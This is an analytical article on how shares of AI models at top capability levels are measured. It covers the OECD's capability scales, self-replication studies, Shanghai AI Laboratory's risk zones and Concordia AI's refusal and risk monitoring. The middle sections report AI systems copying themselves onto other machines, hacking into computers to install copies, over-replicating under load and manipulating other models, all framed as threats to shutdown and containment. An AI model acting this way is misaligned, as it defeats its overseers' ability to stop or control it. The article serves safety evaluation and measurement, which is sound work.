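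Averages also have a weakness, which is that they depend on how the test's designers space the scale. If the designers stretch its upper end, a gap between strong students grows even though nobody's answers have changed. An alternative is to measure how often a randomly chosen student from one group outscores a randomly chosen student from the other, which depends only on the order of the scores. In the example of two groups one standard deviation apart, the student from the higher group scores higher 76% of the time. That figure is the same before and after the equal gain, and it involves no cutoff.

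Ho also favours growth measures, which follow individual students and give schools credit for those on track to become proficient. They would reward a school for helping a student who is still well below the cutoff. But Ho told Blagg that states' definitions of "on track" already differed dramatically.

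## The OECD's five-level scales for AI

The American states had test scores to apply their cutoffs to, but many of the abilities people want to compare between humans and AI have no test. In June 2025, the OECD nevertheless released its AI Capability Indicators, nine scales that each divide a human ability into five levels. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* presents them as groundwork for "a PISA for AI", a future set of tests that would check whether AI can do what people do at school and work.

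The scales themselves are not tests. Experts judged what AI could do in November 2024 and gave one rating per ability. The OECD lists these ratings, along with the kind of AI that best represented each field:

| Scale | Level (1 to 5) | AI behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models such as GPT-4o |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Large language models |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2017 |
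| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems |
| Problem solving | 2 | Planning and checking programs with hand-written logic |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o, and Sony's robot dog AIBO |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Large language models and agents |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

No single system has all nine ratings. A language model would get Level 3 for language but only Level 2 for creativity, and AlphaZero can't hold a conversation. The table doesn't give the share of systems at each level, because each rating describes the best AI in its field. But if the best AI is at Level 3, no system is at Level 4 or 5, so the share in the top level is 0% on every scale.

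### How the experts rate AI

A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The team also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the release.

For each scale, a small group of specialists decided which aspects of the ability mattered. The language group chose six, including reasoning, the number of languages and the ability to learn. Each group then described five levels of increasing difficulty for AI. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as keyword search, and Level 5 covers the full range of the corresponding human ability.

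Next, the specialists looked for evidence to link to the descriptions. The amount varied widely, according to the OECD. The language group sampled half of the roughly 40 types of task that researchers use in that field. The problem-solving group found five to ten AI benchmarks for each level. Creativity had no comprehensive benchmark, so the specialists relied on examples of what existing systems had produced. The upper levels often had no tests, so the specialists made estimates for them.

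Finally, they looked for the highest level at which AI performed "accurately and consistently", as the OECD puts it.

In PISA, students' answers determine where each task belongs on the scale, so a task that seemed easy moves up if it turns out to be hard. The AI scales have no such correction, because the experts decided the order of difficulty when they wrote the descriptions.

The scales also have no common unit. Nothing shows that the step from Level 2 to Level 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 4, or that Level 3 in vision is as advanced as Level 3 in language. The scales also diverge on hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up facts. AI overcomes hallucination only at Level 5 of the knowledge scale, but it can critically evaluate its knowledge at Level 3 of the metacognition scale. The OECD acknowledges that its experts disagreed about how hard the problem is and that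 future versions may need to harmonise the scales.

The OECD's AI scales also don't specify a response probability. PISA's 62% may be arbitrary, but anyone can calculate how the results would change if it were 50% or 80%. The AI scales' phrase "accurately and consistently" could mean success in seven tries out of ten or in 99 out of a hundred, and two experts could interpret it differently without noticing.

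The OECD's rule for when AI reaches a level is also ambiguous. In its overview of the ratings, the OECD requires AI to have most aspects of a level, but in its chapter on method it requires all of them, while allowing that a particular system may lack some. This could decide the rating for language. The experts placed language models on the border between Levels 2 and 3 because the models reasoned poorly, hallucinated and couldn't keep learning as they were used. The models were rated Level 3 because they had most of the other aspects of that level. A strict reading of "all aspects" would have put them at Level 2.

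### Why no AI reached the top levels

The OECD says that the ratings of 2 and 3 are "an indirect consequence of our approach to constructing the inaugural scales". The designers wanted each scale to run from AI's past to a hypothetical future in which AI can do everything people can. They put the steps that AI had already taken at the bottom and the remaining ones at the top, so AI was bound to end up somewhere in the middle.

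Suppose a team had built a chess scale this way in 1990. No program could beat the world champion, so the team would have put that feat near the top. A team starting in 2000, after IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov, would have put it lower to make room for feats that programs had not yet achieved. Both teams would have placed the programs of their day in the middle of the scale, even though programs had improved enormously between 1990 and 2000.

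The top-level share was thus zero because of how the scales were designed. The zero does mean that no AI in 2024 could reproduce the whole of any of the nine human abilities, but the designers knew that before they rated anything, and it doesn't show how far AI was from doing so. At Level 4, the experts found a few vision systems with some of the abilities but judged them too unreliable for the rating. A more lenient pass rule might have put them there.

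The way the scales are built also affects comparisons between AI and people. *From PISA to AI* concludes that AI is "still well behind humans across all scales", but it also notes that ChatGPT can outperform most students on tests like PISA. Both statements can be true because Level 5 is far above what a typical person can do. An AI at Level 5 in language can learn any language on the fly from a small amount of data, and one at Level 5 in social interaction has unlimited social memory and instantly solves even the most complex social problems. No human would fully meet those descriptions. The OECD notes that some scales use average people as the standard and others use experts.

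AI can be superhuman and still get a low rating. The OECD expects AI at the bottom levels to be faster and more accurate than people in many cases, because those levels cover solved problems. The OECD may later extend the scales to abilities that humans lack altogether.

### Problem solving, level by level

The problem-solving scale illustrates how much a rating depends on what the experts chose to count as difficult:

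| Level | What AI can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Solve fully specified problems stated in precise terms, such as equations or scheduling constraints |
| 2 | Solve problems stated in a field's usual concepts, and predict how a situation may change |
| 3 | Solve problems described in everyday language, including word problems and questions about people's intentions |
| 4 | Notice problems in a complex social setting, work out an approach and learn from experience |
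| 5 | Solve unstructured problems that span several fields and involve ethics, emotions and long-term relationships |

The levels differ mostly in how much the AI has to work out before it can start solving a problem, and much less in how hard the problem is to solve. A scheduling problem with thousands of constraints can be Level 1, while a school word problem about two trains is Level 3.

The experts rated AI at Level 2 because of symbolic programs, which follow explicit logical rules. These programs plan deliveries or check computer designs for errors better than any person. The boundary between Levels 1 and 2 is hard to apply even here, because the description of Level 1 already includes planning and scheduling.

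Unlike the symbolic programs, language models could take a problem in ordinary words, which the OECD calls a Level 3 capability. They still got a lower rating, because the experts found them brittle and prone to hallucination, and judged them "more at level 1" in the kinds of problems they could handle. The experts thought this was still true of the preview of o1, an early "reasoning" model from OpenAI that works through intermediate steps before it answers. One number can't represent such a profile well, because a system at Level 3 in one respect and Level 1 in another might get a 1, a 2 or a 3, depending on which respect the experts consider more important.

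### Progress since the ratings

The OECD left more advanced reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, for the next edition. Those models were released within months of the ratings, and AI has improved greatly since.

Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* gives benchmark scores for 2025, which are themselves now out of date. During that year, the best systems rose from about 5% to about 25% correct on Humanity's Last Exam, a deliberately hard test to which specialists in more than 100 subjects contributed. On FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, they rose from about 10% to 25%.

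The Level 1 rating for language models is therefore out of date. Today's models solve mathematics and science problems that are stated in ordinary language and are much harder than the word problems of Level 3. It is less clear whether they reach Level 4, because neither benchmark tests whether an AI can notice a problem in a social setting without being told about it.

Even for Level 3, the scores alone can't produce a new rating, because the OECD never said what score is enough. Transformer reports that leading models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, rose from about 75% in December 2024 to 85% in 2025. If a level required 80%, AI would have reached it during that year, but it would already have met a requirement of 70% and would still have fallen short of 90%.

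The OECD planned its first update for early 2026. Its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* listed keeping the indicators current as one of the team's two priorities for that year. But the update appears not to have come out on schedule. The project's page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, featured no new edition in June 2026, and in July the OECD was still presenting the 2025 trial version. The published ratings were then 20 months old.

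An update could change the ratings by recognising new abilities or by revising the level descriptions, and the OECD intends to do both. If problem solving moved from Level 2 to Level 3 in an edition with new descriptions, readers couldn't tell how much of the change came from improvements in AI. Arkansas had the same problem when its proficiency rate fell because the state had raised its cutoff. The OECD could avoid this problem by also rating the new systems against the 2025 descriptions.

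### The case for describing AI in levels

The OECD's main argument for the scales is that people can understand them. *From PISA to AI* gives the example of o1's score of 0.893 on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Few people outside the field know what the number means, and even specialists can't tell from it whether the model is ready for use throughout the economy. A minister can learn from the scales that AI can solve problems described in everyday language but can't yet notice problems for itself, which the score doesn't show.

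Another advantage of comparing AI with human abilities is that those abilities change slowly. A benchmark loses its value once most systems do well on it, and the best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose about fivefold during 2025. A description of what a good teacher can do will stay useful for longer. The scales also cover abilities that benchmarks neglect, and they show where tests are missing. The OECD planned a workshop in 2026 to choose levels that need new tests, with development to begin in 2027.

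These reasons justify having the descriptions more than they justify trusting the numbers attached to them, especially in calculations. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) uses the numbers in calculations to estimate which occupations are closest to what AI can do. It compares the levels an occupation requires with the levels AI has reached and combines the differences into an "AI Capability Gap index". A small gap means that AI could do much of the occupation's work.

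The OECD had already sketched the approach with a teaching task, adapting lessons to students' needs. It tentatively judged that the task requires Level 5 in language, Level 5 in social interaction and Level 4 in problem solving. AI is at Levels 3, 2 and 2 respectively, so it falls short by two, three and two levels.

InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but LPL’s chief economist sees potential* (2026) reports the results for about 900 occupations. Office and administrative work had the smallest gap of any major group, at 0.8, followed by production work at 2.0. The gap was 5.8 for legal and educational occupations and 6.4 for community and social service. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the OECD doesn't present these figures as a forecast of job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and what society wants.

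The ranking is plausible, and a rough measure may be enough to separate data entry from social work. But combining gaps in this way assumes that the levels are comparable in size, and the scales can't establish that. The results are also sensitive to the ratings. According to InvestmentNews, if AI advanced by one level in its cognitive abilities, exposure would spread to computing, finance and parts of management and the life sciences. Ratings from 2024 could easily be off by about one level by now. If the index relies on them, it probably understates how exposed these occupations are today.

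The scales' breadth makes them useful to a labour ministry but is a drawback for measuring dangerous capabilities. The OECD hopes the scales will help show which levels of performance raise safety concerns, but it says they are too broad for evaluating specific applications. To reach Level 5 in problem solving, an AI would have to resolve conflicts and detect subtle bullying, but it would need neither skill to find a way into a hospital's computer network. A system could therefore be capable of severe harm while the share of systems at Level 5 remained zero.

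## The finding that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves

A study can avoid the breadth of the OECD's scales by testing a single dangerous capability. In March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai did this for self-replication, an AI system's ability to make a working copy of itself. Their paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, reported that 11 of the 32 systems tested, or 34%, could do it. Self-replication worries safety researchers because an AI that had spread to other computers would be hard to shut down, since someone would have to find and stop every copy.

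Each system had ten trials. A trial succeeded if the system, without human help, created a separate running copy of itself with the same functions on another device it had access to. Systems that succeeded at least once were counted among the 11, and the other 21 failed all ten trials.

The success rates of the 11 systems varied widely. The systems built on Mistral-Large-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in seven trials out of ten. Qwen2.5-14B succeeded in three, although it has only about 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and is small enough to run on a personal computer. Pan and colleagues report 11 successful systems in their main results, but elsewhere they mention nine, which would make the share 28%.

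### What one success in ten means

If a system succeeds in a share p of its trials and the trials are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is

P(counted) = 1 − (1 − p)^10

The table compares this pass rule with a stricter one that requires success in most trials, meaning at least six of the ten.

| System's true success rate | Chance of passing with one success in ten | Chance of passing with six in ten |
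|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | practically 0% |
| 5% | 40% | practically 0% |
| 10% | 65% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 97% | 5% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 38% |
| 70% | practically 100% | 85% |

If all 32 systems had a success rate of 5%, about 13 of them would pass on average, more than the 11 that did. The headline figure is therefore compatible with no system being able to copy itself reliably. The individual results rule out that possibility, since a system with a 5% success rate would almost never succeed in seven out of ten attempts.

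Under the stricter rule, Qwen2.5-14B would not pass, so at most ten systems could. If only the two systems at 70% passed, the share would be 6%.

The number of trials matters as much as the number of successes required. If one success is enough to pass, a system with a 5% success rate has a 40% chance of passing in ten trials and a 99% chance in a hundred. Under that rule, extra trials can raise the share of systems that pass but can't lower it.

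If the testers scored each trial correctly, 11 is also the minimum number of systems that could sometimes succeed at this task. No system that can't copy itself would pass, but some that can would be missed. For example, a system that succeeds 10% of the time fails all ten trials about a third of the time.

There is a good case for applying the lenient rule to a dangerous capability. If a system can retry easily and unnoticed, a low success rate only delays the first copy. Pan and colleagues also point out that the copy has the same abilities as the original, so it could make further copies.

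Reliability matters more when attempts are limited. Suppose each copy can make ten attempts before someone shuts it down. A system with a 30% success rate produces an average of three new copies for each one lost, so the population grows. At a 5% success rate, it produces only half a copy, so the population dies out. The population would need more than 20 attempts per copy to grow. Which rule is better therefore depends on how quickly defenders react, which ten laboratory trials can't measure.

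Reliability also matters because a task with several steps fails if any one of them fails. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes an AI agent that succeeded about 80%, 53% and 88% of the time at three successive steps, so it completed all three only about 37% of the time.

### Which systems the team chose

All 32 models were open-weight, meaning anyone could download their parameters. Pan and colleagues chose such models because a copy of a system built on a company's private model would still depend on the company's servers and would stop working if the company turned them off. The choice was sensible, but it excluded many of the strongest models of the time. According to the team, even the best models in the study ranked well below OpenAI's o1 on public leaderboards.

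At the other end, the study included many small models. The paper's list of models contains 13 with fewer than 10 billion parameters. None of them succeeded, and neither did the two models between 10 and 14 billion. Leaving out small models therefore raises the share without changing any result:

| Systems included | Successful | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11 of 32 | 34% |
| At least 10 billion parameters | 11 of 19 | 58% |
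| At least 14 billion parameters | 11 of 17 | 65% |
| Under 10 billion parameters | 0 of 13 | 0% |

The team tested small models to learn how self-replication depends on size. Comparing large and small versions from the same family keeps many other factors similar. The success rate rose with a model's general ability as measured by the benchmark LiveBench (a correlation of 0.69), and no system whose model scored below 39 succeeded. But models chosen for this comparison are a poor basis for calculating a share, because each weak model added lowers the share.

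The right share depends on the question. A model with 1.7 billion parameters is little help in judging whether capable open-weight models can copy themselves. But an estimate of how many of the models in use have the ability would have to include small ones. It would also have to account for how many people run each model, because the study gives popular and obscure models the same weight.

### Why a confidence interval misleads

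A standard 95% confidence interval for 11 of 32 is about 20% to 52%, but it depends on two assumptions that don't hold here.

The 95% confidence interval assumes that the researchers drew the 32 systems at random from a larger population. If they repeatedly drew samples this way, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the population's true share. PISA comes close to random sampling, but the Fudan team picked well-known models, which don't represent any defined population. A reasonable change in the selection, such as excluding the 13 smallest models, can move the share outside the interval, to 58%.

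The other assumption is that each system provides independent evidence. The 32 models come from nine families, and some are closely related. Seven belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, and an eighth is a Qwen model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained further. DeepSeek's other model in the study is a version of Meta's Llama. Two more are the July and November 2024 releases of Mistral-Large, which are the same size. If one model can copy itself, a closely related one probably can too. Adding three near-identical versions of Qwen2.5-32B that could also copy themselves would raise the share from 34% to 40% and narrow the interval, while adding almost no new evidence.

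Survey statisticians handle this problem by calculating an effective sample size:

effective size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where n is the number of systems, m is the average number per family and r measures how much members of a family resemble each other, from 0 (no more than strangers) to 1 (identical). Here m is about 3.6. If r were 0.5, the 32 systems would provide as much information as 14 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 15% to 60%. The 0.5 is only an illustration. The true value is hard to estimate because each family mixes sizes, and a large Qwen model may behave more like a large Llama than like a small Qwen.

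A similar correction can greatly increase standard errors when evaluators ask a model the same questions repeatedly. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing test results, cites research in which the corrected standard errors were more than three times the uncorrected ones.

Deciding which models are independent is difficult. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) trained two models of the same design on the same data and called them independent because each began from its own random values. By that standard, Llama and DeepSeek's version of Llama are not independent, because DeepSeek built its version from the original. But even two models that meet the standard may succeed and fail at the same tasks because they learned from the same text, so a share of systems needs a stricter kind of independence.

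An interval makes more sense for the success rate of a single system. The Fudan team reset the test environment before every trial, so ten trials of one system are roughly independent. Seven successes in ten give an interval of about 40% to 89%, and three in ten give 11% to 60%. These ranges overlap, so ten trials are too few to show that Qwen2.5-32B is much better at the task than Qwen2.5-14B. For readers who care only about these 32 systems, the small number of trials is also the main source of uncertainty in the count. If the study were repeated, some systems might move into or out of the count by chance.

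### Objections to the task and the definition

The definition covers copying to a device "which it has access to". Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that this leaves out getting into a computer whose owner hasn't granted access. It also leaves out paying for a computer. The Fudan result therefore covers only part of autonomous replication and adaptation, a broader concept developed by the evaluation group METR, in which an AI also earns money, buys computing power and changes its strategy when it fails.

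Pan and colleagues reply that acquiring resources and self-copying are separate abilities, which researchers can test separately. They add that users increasingly give AI agents access to other devices for convenience, and that an agent may come across such access by accident. These replies justify the test as a measure of self-copying, but they are a weaker defence of the team's conclusion that AI has passed a "red line", because an AI that can copy itself only where someone has given it access is much easier to contain.

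A stricter definition might also require the copy to last. The *SOCK* benchmark (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) defines self-replication as the ability to make a working copy that persists, and to do so in different computing environments. It gives models separate levels for replication and persistence. A system that passed the Fudan test could get a low persistence level, because a Fudan trial ended once the copy was running and had answered a greeting.

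It is also unclear how much the result depends on elicitation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had found that their models failed at important parts of related tasks, and Pan and colleagues suspect that the companies hadn't brought out the models' full abilities. Pan and colleagues describe their own scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and act, as generic. But Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, the project's web page, credits a "novel capability elicitation technique" and calls the scaffolding optimised. The companies' tasks were also different, as they mostly tested separate steps and used another model for the copy. The difference between the 11 systems' success and the companies' failures therefore can't be attributed to the models alone.

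Another objection is that Pan and colleagues told the systems to copy themselves. They accept that the test measures what a system can do rather than what it tends to do, but point out that a malicious user could give the same instruction.

### Newer results

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, argue that success at replication is a poor measure of risk. They work mainly at Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also sorts models into risk zones. In one of their tests, AI agents had to keep an online service fast when demand rose, which they could do by starting more copies of the service. The main results list 13 entries for ten models, some of which appear both with and without a reasoning mode. All 13 started at least one copy in at least seven out of ten trials. Under this looser definition of replication, the share of systems counted as capable is 100%, whether a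 system must succeed once or in most trials.

The entries differed in whether they made more copies than the job required. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both replicated in every trial, but only Qwen made too many copies, and it did so every time. Nine of the 13 entries made too many at least once, and seven did so in at least half of their trials. Zhang and colleagues report that more than half of the 21 models in their full study showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. That figure describes behaviour under pressure, so it can't be used to check the Fudan figure of 34%.

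Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, set a harder task in May 2026. Each system first had to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and then install a working copy there. Seven of ten models succeeded at least once, but the success rates varied enormously:

| Model | Successful runs, excluding refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 | 33% |
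| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.5-35B | none | 0% |

Only Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in most runs, so the stricter pass rule would reduce the share from 70% to 10%. Under the lenient rule, passing can depend on luck. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of its runs, so it would have had only a 44% chance of passing with ten runs. The Claude and GPT models can't copy their own parameters, which stay on company servers, so they installed a Qwen model instead. If a system had to copy itself to pass, as in the Fudan study, only the three successful Qwen models would qualify, and the share would fall to 30%.

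The list also includes older versions of some models. Without the two earlier Claude models, the two earlier GPT models and Qwen3.5-35B, whose successor was also tested, all five remaining models succeed. The progress within each model line is more informative than any of these shares. Claude Opus went from 6% to 81% in three releases over nine months.

The rates above exclude runs in which a model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and counting refusals as failures lowers its rate from 33% to 15%. Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring what a model could do if someone got round them, but counting them gives a better idea of what an ordinary user would get. The targets were also easy, with a single weakness and no further defences. Experts interviewed for the Live Science article *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more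 concerned about criminals using AI agents to automate known attacks than about AI spreading on its own.

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) describes tests of self-replication at Anthropic using simulated household devices. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model tested that completed the whole process, according to the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with up to 30 billion parameters completed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

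The definition of self-replication was again in dispute. The simulated devices required no login, and the model that directed the copying ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. According to The Dispute Index, the software executive Gregory Kurtzer objected that the experiments showed no self-replication. The difference between the tasks also explains why Qwen2.5-14B was one of the 11 successes in the Fudan study, yet no open-weight model of its size completed Anthropic's test 19 months later.

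## Risk zones and model counts from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, draws two lines for each risk to sort AI models into three zones, whereas the Fudan team judged self-replication against a single red line. The lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies this three-zone scheme to risks ranging from cyberattacks to large-scale persuasion.

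The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks a risk the laboratory considers intolerable. Developers can release a model in the green zone as usual if they keep monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Developers should suspend development or deployment of a model in the red zone. The top-level share is the percentage of models in the red zone.

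### The yellow lines for cyberattacks

For cyberattacks, the laboratory proposed two yellow lines, because an AI can either help a human attacker or attack on its own.

The line for helping humans uses CyBench, a set of 40 tasks from professional-level hacking competitions. In each task, the model has to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag", by exploiting a security weakness. It gets a computer with hacking tools, internet access and one run, in which it can submit up to three answers. The laboratory then calculates

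safety score = 1 − share of tasks solved

and places the yellow line at 0.6. A model crosses the line if its score is lower than that, which means solving at least 17 of the 40 tasks. The best model in July 2025, DeepSeek-R1, solved ten.

The yellow line for autonomous attacks uses PACEbench, the laboratory's own test. It had 15 scenarios: nine with a single known vulnerability, three with several computers, one in which each break-in opens the way to the next, and two with a firewall. These four groups counted for 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% of the total score. A model passed a scenario if it succeeded in at least one of five tries, and it crossed the yellow line if its total score was more than 50%. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 41.7%.

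Because of the weights, a model that solved every scenario in the first two groups would score exactly 50% and stay in the green zone. A model can therefore cross this second line only if it gets past a firewall or makes progress on the chain of break-ins.

The red line for cyberattacks has no numerical threshold. It is the ability to cause real-world destruction, which the laboratory thinks current benchmarks can't properly test. The laboratory wants more realistic simulations and a final judgment by security experts. So no score on CyBench or PACEbench could have put a model in the red zone.

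### The results of July 2025

The laboratory tested 18 models from seven developers and found none in the red zone. How many were in the yellow zone depended on the risk:

| Risk | Zones of the models |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
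| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Possibly most yellow |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

The entry for biological and chemical weapons is vague because the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. Two of them, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, found errors in laboratory protocols about 45% of the time, compared with 38% for human experts. But the laboratory wanted a closer study of how an attacker might use such help before it made a stronger claim. Anyone calculating the share of models above the yellow line for this risk would have to decide whether to count models that are only "possibly" above it.

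### Why a share of zero says little

A share of zero doesn't show how close the models are to the yellow line. On CyBench, the share above the line is 0% whether the best model solves one task or 16. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety and helped write the framework behind the zones, also runs CyBench. In its report for the third quarter of 2025, the best score was 40%, or 16 tasks. Concordia may have used different settings, but by the laboratory's rule that model was one task short of the yellow zone. The best score rose from 25% in July to 40% a few months later, but the share would have been zero both times.

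The laboratory proposed the yellow lines for cyberattacks after seeing the results, and it put them above every model it had tested. The all-green result therefore depends partly on where it put the lines. The missing top levels on the OECD's scales have a similar effect. The yellow lines could still be useful as warnings for future models.

The laboratory could not rule out that leading models had already crossed the yellow lines, and it recommended stronger safeguards for any model approaching them. Its tests may have missed some of the models' abilities because runs on CyBench ended after 30 messages. Scores also depended on settings. Qwen3-32B solved 5% of the tasks with its reasoning mode off and 17.5% with it on.

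Even a perfect test would leave a problem of numbers. If a share p of all models were in the red zone, a random sample of n models would contain none of them with a probability of

P(none in the red zone) = (1 − p)^n

If 14% of AI systems were in the top capability level, the chance that a random sample of 20 models would include none of them would be 0.86 to the twentieth power, or about 5%. Finding none among 20 models therefore rules out only shares above roughly 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. The limit is 15% with 18 models and 26% with ten. Ruling out a share above 1% would take about 300 models, far more than anyone tests. The laboratory chose its 18 models for variety, not at random, so even these limits don't strictly apply.

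A margin of 14 percentage points is too wide here, though it would be tolerable for most purposes. The red zone is supposed to contain models whose development or release should stop, so even one model in it would require action.

### Harder scenarios in version 1.5

In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, published version 1.5 of the laboratory's assessment. It updates the work on five of the seven risks and lists 13 newer models, ten of which took the cyber test. The team added 17 scenarios to PACEbench and changed the weights:

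| Type of scenario | July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single vulnerability | 9 scenarios, 30% of the score | 17 scenarios, 20% |
| Several computers | 3 scenarios, 20% | 7 scenarios, 30% |
| Chain of break-ins | 1 scenario, 20% | 5 scenarios, 30% |
| Firewall | 2 scenarios, 30% | 3 scenarios, 20% |
| Best score | 41.7% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 33.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

The harder scenarios didn't change any model's zone, because no model took the cyber test in both versions and version 1.5 doesn't assign zones for cyberattacks. If the old yellow line of 50% still applied, all ten models would be in the green zone.

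The best score fell even though the best model was newer, almost certainly because the test was harder. The new weights explain only part of the drop, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have scored about 38% with the old ones. If the yellow line stays at 50% while the tasks get harder, a model needs more ability to reach it, so the warning comes later. The laboratory could have measured the change by running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the new scenarios, just as PISA repeats old tasks to keep its scale constant.

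Liu and colleagues also write that no model got past any of the three firewalls, but their table of scores shows Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 each getting past one. If the text is right, Claude's total falls from 33.5% to about 27%, which is still in the green zone. For someone who runs a protected website, though, whether none or three of the ten models got past a firewall matters more than the zone.

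A share of 100%, like a share of zero, can hide differences between models. One persuasion experiment tested how often each of ten models could manipulate other AI models' votes. Success rates ranged from 65% for GPT-5.2 to 94% for ByteDance's Doubao, so the share of successful manipulators would be 100% with a cutoff of 50%, but 30% with a cutoff of 90%.

### Two tests of refusing harmful requests

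Concordia has monitored AI risks regularly since late 2025. Its platform covers models from 15 developers and four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Each model gets a capability score, a safety score and a risk index based on both, so a very capable model with strong safeguards can have a low index. In the first report, for the third quarter of 2025, the GPT and Claude families had consistently low indices in all four areas.

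That report includes two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests about biology, SciKnowEval and SOSBench-Bio:

| | SciKnowEval | SOSBench-Bio |
|---|---|---|
| Models that refused more than 80% of requests | 40% | 15% |
| Models with the lowest refusal rates | 35% refused less than half | 35% refused less than a fifth |

The subject and the 80% cutoff are the same for SciKnowEval and SOSBench-Bio, but the share of models above the cutoff is more than twice as high on SciKnowEval. The requests in SOSBench-Bio seem to be harder for models to recognise as harmful or to refuse, so the mix of tasks affected the share here.

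The shares are also coarse. Every percentage of models in the report's summary is a multiple of five, as it would be for a list of 20 models. If there were 20, each model accounted for five percentage points, and eight models passed the mark on the first test and three on the second.

In the bottom row of the table, about a third of models refused less than 50% of requests on one test and less than 20% on the other. Comparing refusal rates at the same point in the ranking shows how much harder the second test was, without depending on the 80% mark. Ho's advice to report scores at several percentiles would work here too.

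These figures describe safeguards, so a high share is good, unlike a high share of models with a dangerous capability. A model that refuses every request may still have the knowledge to answer, and Concordia tests that knowledge separately. Four models did better than human experts at troubleshooting biological protocols, and two did better at planning cloning experiments. None did better on questions about DNA and protein sequences, where the best model scored 71.5 and the experts 79. The mix of tasks therefore affects capability counts as well, even within one field.

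### The highest risk index

Concordia also tracks the highest risk index any model has reached. In the year covered by the first report, this maximum rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

As with systems A, B and C, one much more dangerous model can raise the maximum while the share barely changes. But the maximum can never fall, even if every developer improves its safeguards, because it records the highest index so far. The index also mixes capability and safety, so a 31% rise could come from models that are better at hacking or from models that refuse less. The capability scores suggest that greater skill explains at least part of the rise. The best CyBench score rose from 25% to 40% over the year, and the best score on a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities rose from 55.4 to 91.7. However, the model with the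 best score isn't necessarily the one with the highest index.

In later reports, the two components moved separately. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, the report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety regarding loss of control stagnated. In August 2026, a few weeks after launching version 2.0 of the platform, Concordia AI announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

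A severalfold rise is far larger than the 31% rise in the first report, but if the new version also changed the tests or the formula, some of the increase comes from those changes. The number of models over the threshold is useful, but readers also need to know how many models Concordia tested to learn how common the capability has become.

### How far a capability has spread

The best argument for using the share of models at the top level is that it measures how widely a capability has spread, which the highest level reached by any model doesn't. If only one company's model can carry out a serious cyberattack, that company can restrict access, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. If half of all models can do it, an attacker who fails to get help from one can turn to another, so good safeguards at a single company achieve much less.

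Spread matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can reverse it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for Concordia and the Chinese AI company Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain that once people have downloaded a model, developers can't recall it or see how people use it. Attackers can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and share the altered copy widely, so a high refusal rate at release offers limited protection. Tse and colleagues therefore want extra precautions to start at a lower capability level for open-weight models than for closed ones.

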